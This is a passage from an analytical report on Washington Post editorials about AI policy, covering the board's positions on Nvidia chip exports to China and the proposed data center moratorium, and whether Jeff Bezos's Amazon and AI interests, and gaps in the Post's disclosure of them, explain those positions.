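The board's earlier editorial, on the H20 deal, appeared on August 11, 2025, a few weeks after O'Neal took charge. iNFOnews.ca's *Editorial Roundup* carries it in full. The board called the deal "bad for America" and said a few billion dollars did nothing to reduce the risk of transferring advanced technology. It also feared other countries would stop trusting Washington to hold firm on export controls. In an excerpt printed by The Flip Side, Bloomberg's editorial board had a similar worry about Japan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation the controls depend on.

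Most of the August editorial, however, is about favoritism, and it never says whether the H20 was too dangerous to sell. It argues that chief executives had learned they could escape a policy that hurt them by offering Trump something he wanted. Its examples include Apple's Tim Cook, who gave Trump a glass disk on a gold base and won relief from new levies on semiconductors, and the "golden share" the government took in U.S. Steel. Smaller companies can't afford the lobbyists to get such deals, and the board warned that a future Democratic president might use the precedent even more aggressively.

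By December, security had become the board's main concern. One likely reason is that the chip was different. Nvidia had designed the H20 to satisfy Biden's limits, while the H200 was better than anything on the Chinese market. The three new editorial writers may be another reason. Two editorials are too few to tell which mattered more.

The two editorials don't show whether the overhaul changed the board's position, because O'Neal was in charge for both. No Post editorial on the October 2022 controls or Biden's January 2025 rule has turned up for comparison, though Shipley ran the section at both times and his board may well have written about them. The two editorials do show that the mandate to defend free markets has not made the Post an advocate of unrestricted chip sales.

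The question became more pressing in November 2026, when Trump intervened to get Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had been in trouble over his relationship with an executive at a Singaporean company under investigation for allegedly shipping top Nvidia chips to China. Huang denies diverting chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes a Foreign Affairs article that called the loopholes in the controls far more important than Huang. By then the administration had proposed new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, which Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, called overdue.

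Trump left tighter chip limits in place even as he backed Huang, according to a Post news report excerpted in Political Wire's *Trump Delivers Setback to China Hawks* (2026). The Journal's board therefore went too far when it concluded, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia and Trump's State Capitalism* (2026), that Trump was treating export controls as "notional".

The Post's opinion section published a piece on Huang's Senate testimony on December 3. RealClearPolitics' *What the Nvidia Hearing Left Unanswered* (2026) lists it without an author, so it may be an editorial, but the headline doesn't indicate a position on chip sales.

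## Do the owner's business interests explain the board's positions?

Many critics think Bezos's business interests explain the Post's editorials on AI. Data centers, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models, are the best test of that idea. Amazon is one of the world's leading data center operators, and the board published at least five editorials about data centers between February and July 2026, all hostile to the people trying to stop their construction.

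### The 2026 editorials

In December 2025, Senator Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new data centers. In a February editorial, the board called this his "worst idea yet". The Patriot Post's *The Data Center Conundrum* (2026) approvingly quotes the board's line that a national ban "would make the Luddites look good", a reference to the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The board also accused politicians like Sanders of "fearmongering" about water use and environmental harm, according to Common Dreams, and said he should "be ecstatic about how much AI can help workers".

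Sanders said the editorial was no surprise, since Bezos owned the paper and was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics. The $200 billion is Amazon's planned investment, not Bezos's own money.

On March 25, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to impose the moratorium. In an editorial that day, "Bernie Sanders Doubles Down on His Dumbest Idea", the board called him "the leading Luddite of the 2020s". According to Robinson (2026) in *The Bezos Post Editorial Page Has Become a Mouthpiece for Pro-Billionaire Propaganda*, the board also compared him to someone who opposed the invention of the lightbulb.

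On April 6, Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilor who had just voted for a data center, woke to find that someone had fired 13 shots at his home and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The board's April 8 editorial on the shooting described a "mob-like movement" and said opposition to AI could turn into "an irrational frenzy". The board had reason to be alarmed about violence. Extremism researchers quoted in *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?*, from the energy news site Heatmap, said developers were right to be concerned. But one gunman is poor evidence about other opponents of data centers. By late March, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums through their local governments, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

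On June 8, the board criticized "finger-in-the-wind" politicians who opposed new data center projects. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York became the first governor to order a statewide moratorium on data centers, and the board criticized her the next day. According to the Lexington Institute's *Data Center Moratorium Hurts New Yorkers*, the board emphasized that many other Democratic governors saw the value of data centers and had resisted the pressure.

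The politicians had at least judged public opinion correctly. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and only one town sided with the industry. Merino (2026), in *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1*, described the vote as a sign of backlash. No Post editorial on the results has turned up. An editorial board has no duty to agree with voters, and a lopsided vote doesn't refute its arguments.

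Some lists of the Post's editorials on data centers include pieces that aren't editorials. Common Dreams lists six headlines as editorials, but at least two are from guest op-eds. One, from March 24, argued that halting construction would entrench inequality. The other, from May 28, was by a retired Air Force officer who called data centers essential to military power. The remaining four, on jobs, energy bills and children, could be editorials, columns or op-eds.

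### The case against Sanders's bill

According to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers*, the opinion section argues that America needs data centers to boost the economy, compete with China and power the AI revolution. The board's February editorial added that they benefit workers. One objection is that the board attacked a ban without discussing the conditions for lifting it.

The draft text, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), does contain such conditions. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passed one or more laws that:

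- required the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release;
- shared the economic gains of AI with workers and put policies in place to prevent job losses;
- ensured that later data centers didn't raise consumers' electricity bills or worsen climate change, had the consent of the communities affected, received no government subsidy and created union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The draft sets no end date, although Common Dreams calls it a two-year moratorium.

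*Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, a newsletter post, complains that the Post and other critics seem not to have read any of this. But the newsletter also misreads the bill, saying that any one of eight listed laws would be enough to lift the moratorium. The draft joins the conditions with "and", so Congress would have to meet all eight, including the one about climate change. A moratorium that hard to lift could last for many years, so the board's word "ban" is not unfair.

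The safety condition would not have softened the board's position either, because in May the board objected even to a voluntary review of models before release. The board's point about China also has some force, because the bill would stop American construction whatever Beijing did. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, made the same argument and called a moratorium "idiocy". Sanders tried to deal with foreign competition by proposing to ban exports of AI data center hardware to any country without comparable laws. That would slow countries that depend on American chips, but China could keep building with its own.

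The board's case is weaker on electricity bills, a constant concern for people living near data centers. Truthdig's *WaPo Goes to Bat for Data Centers* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that wholesale power near data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier. Robinson says the editorials on Sanders don't discuss energy use. To change the minds of people with higher bills, the board would have to start with those bills, and the March editorial's use of "lunatic fringe" probably didn't help persuade them.

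### What Bezos and the Post have at stake

Bezos stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021 but is still its executive chairman and largest shareholder. Truthdig put the value of his shares at over $200 billion in November 2025. That is about 800 times the $250 million he paid for the Post, so even a small change in Amazon's share price affects his wealth more than anything the newspaper could earn.

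On balance, Amazon had a great deal to lose from a moratorium on new data centers and from the export ban. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, rents out computing power from hundreds of data centers in more than 50 countries and has much higher profit margins than its retail business. As of June 2026, Amazon was spending about $60 billion on new data centers in Missouri, Mississippi, Indiana and Pennsylvania. A moratorium might make its existing sites more valuable by keeping competitors from building, but Sanders's bill would also have forbidden upgrades to those sites. The export ban could have kept Amazon from equipping many of its data centers abroad.

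Bezos also has AI interests outside Amazon. He is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that began with $6.2 billion and had raised $18 billion by June 2026. He has been seeking another $100 billion for a fund to buy industrial companies and improve them with AI. Robinson counts at least half a dozen other AI companies that Bezos backs. All of them need computing power, and they would generally benefit from fewer rules.

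The Post also has a business interest of its own. In 2025 it signed an agreement under which OpenAI pays to show Post articles and links to people who ask ChatGPT about the news. OpenAI is building large data centers too, and it has a $138 billion agreement to use Amazon's cloud.

Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had a financial interest in the order against Anthropic's models, which the June 15 editorial attacked. But the editorial also scolded Anthropic for its marketing, a criticism that a board trying to please investors would probably have left out.

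### Did the board tell its readers?

Newspapers usually handle such conflicts by disclosing the financial interest to readers. The Post did this under the Graham family, which also owned the education company Kaplan, and for years under Bezos. Marcus told NPR that in her time the editorial page "never knowingly failed to disclose" a conflict.

Folkenflik found at least three editorials within two weeks in October 2025 that omitted the usual disclosure of Bezos's interests. One praised a military plan for small nuclear reactors, a year after Amazon had bought a stake in a company developing them to power its data centers. Another urged Washington, D.C., to speed up approval of self-driving cars, less than three weeks after Amazon's Zoox had named the city as its next market. The third defended Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom, which Amazon was helping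 to pay for. After Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia, asked about the omission, the Post added the donation to the text without telling readers about the change. The addition suggests that the editors agreed the donation should have been disclosed. Neither the Post nor O'Neal answered NPR's questions.

In June 2026, Paul Farhi, who had been a Post reporter for 35 years, examined the paper's data center articles for Washingtonian. He could not find one editorial or opinion column against construction in the previous six months. Some pieces disclosed that Bezos owns the Post, but often they did not, and he found even less disclosure of the OpenAI agreement. The news pages were better about disclosure. On June 7, a front-page story about opposition to an Amazon data center in Ohio disclosed the connection, but the next day's editorial on politicians who oppose data centers did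 not.

Neither journalist says how many articles he read, so readers can't calculate a rate from their findings. Farhi's search covered guest op-eds and columns as well as editorials. Truthdig's article, a critique from the media watchdog FAIR, also covers news stories, several of which it says lacked a disclosure. That is in tension with Farhi's praise for the newsroom, though he qualified it with "generally".

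These are the editorials for which there is some evidence, plus three on data centers for which there is none:

| Date | Subject | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Trump's AI investment | No, according to Truthdig |
| October 15, 2025 | Small military reactors | No, according to Folkenflik |
| October 18, 2025 | Self-driving cars in Washington | No, according to Folkenflik |
| October 25, 2025 | White House ballroom | Added a day later, according to Folkenflik |
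| Fall 2025 | New Jersey electricity rates | No, according to Truthdig |
| February 2026 | Sanders's "worst idea yet" | Yes, according to a critic in Common Dreams |
| March 25, 2026 | Sanders's bill | Unknown |
| April 8, 2026 | Indianapolis shooting | Unknown |
| April 30, 2026 | Sanders and Chinese scientists | No, according to Common Dreams |
| June 8, 2026 | Politicians against data centers | No, according to Washingtonian |
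| July 15, 2026 | New York's moratorium | Unknown |

People looking for omissions compiled most of this record, so it probably makes the Post look worse than a full count would. Still, the June omission is harder to excuse because the board had disclosed Amazon's investments in February, when it wrote about the same subject, stopping data centers.

Olivia Petersen, a Post spokesperson, would not discuss particular articles but told Washingtonian that the Post aims to make Bezos's ownership clear in editorials that mention him or Amazon "in a meaningful way". She added that the paper's website states his ownership and its disclosure practices. This is a strange standard for a conflict of interest, because an editorial can defend the whole data center industry without naming Amazon, and so need no disclosure, even though Amazon gains just as much from the argument.

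### Interest, mandate or conviction

The board's opposition to a moratorium is easy to explain without Amazon's business interests, because a congressional ban on building data centers would clearly violate the section's free-market mandate. *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the bill "heavy-handed", and the Washington Examiner ran an editorial headlined "The data center doomers must be defeated".

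Bloomberg's editorial board, which doesn't work for Bezos, reached the same conclusion on May 5. Its *Data Centers Aren't the Enemy* (2026) said a national moratorium would be "a historic mistake". The full text, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *Data centers aren't the enemy*, notes that data centers supply nearly half the revenue of Loudoun County, Virginia. It also says one of the world's largest data centers has about the same water footprint as two and a half fast-food restaurants.

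But Bloomberg's board also granted that data centers can be loud and ugly and use a lot of power. It wanted them to report their water use and pay for the infrastructure upgrades they require, which would partly meet Sanders's condition on electricity bills. The available passages from the Post's editorials contain no such proposals. A board can defend data centers and still ask their owners, including Amazon, to pay more.

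Not every newspaper defends the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called data center construction "runaway" and cited a poll in which 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community. In this small sample, a board's general view of markets predicts its position better than whether Bezos owns the paper.

Robinson's own list of Post editorials is evidence against his view that the page exists largely to serve its owner's financial interests. The board has opposed rent control, free buses, congestion pricing and a rail safety bill, and has written about capital gains taxes in the Netherlands. Some of its positions, such as opposing taxes on the rich, would save Bezos money. But most of the others have little to do with him, and a board concerned only with Amazon would be unlikely to write about them.

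That doesn't clear Bezos, because he set the mandate. He has large investments in AI, and he chose principles that favor light regulation and then an editor to carry them out. The editors may sincerely hold these views. James Hohmann, O'Neal's deputy, hosted a podcast episode in May called "Why Data Centers Don't Deserve So Much Hate" and called climate activists a "cult" on it, so he doesn't seem to be following instructions reluctantly. None of the critics reports that Bezos ordered any editorial on AI, but he would rarely have needed to after choosing the principles and the person who hired the writers.

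Free-market principles or sincere belief could explain the board's positions, but neither gives an editor a reason to leave out disclosures. Carelessness might explain the omissions, especially in a section that had lost so many experienced people, but that explanation is less convincing for those that came after NPR had publicized the problem.

Subsidies would be a better test of the board's motives than moratoriums, because a free-market page ought to oppose government subsidies for data centers, and ending them could cost Amazon money. An editorial demanding an end to them would be good evidence that the board puts its free-market mandate ahead of the owner's interest, but none has been found. The October 2025 editorial on small reactors is weak evidence of the opposite, because it called a government program "a worthy gamble", which isn't an obvious free-market position, and Amazon had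 a stake in the technology.

The December 2025 editorial on Nvidia's H200 chips leaned against letting the company sell them to China, which suited Amazon, a buyer of Nvidia's chips. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials at Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff they supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The editorial therefore isn't strong evidence of the board's independence, even though it went against a big American technology company. It doesn't follow that the board was doing Amazon a favor, because the editorial left out the argument most useful to Amazon, the Journal board's point about the supply of chips for American buyers.
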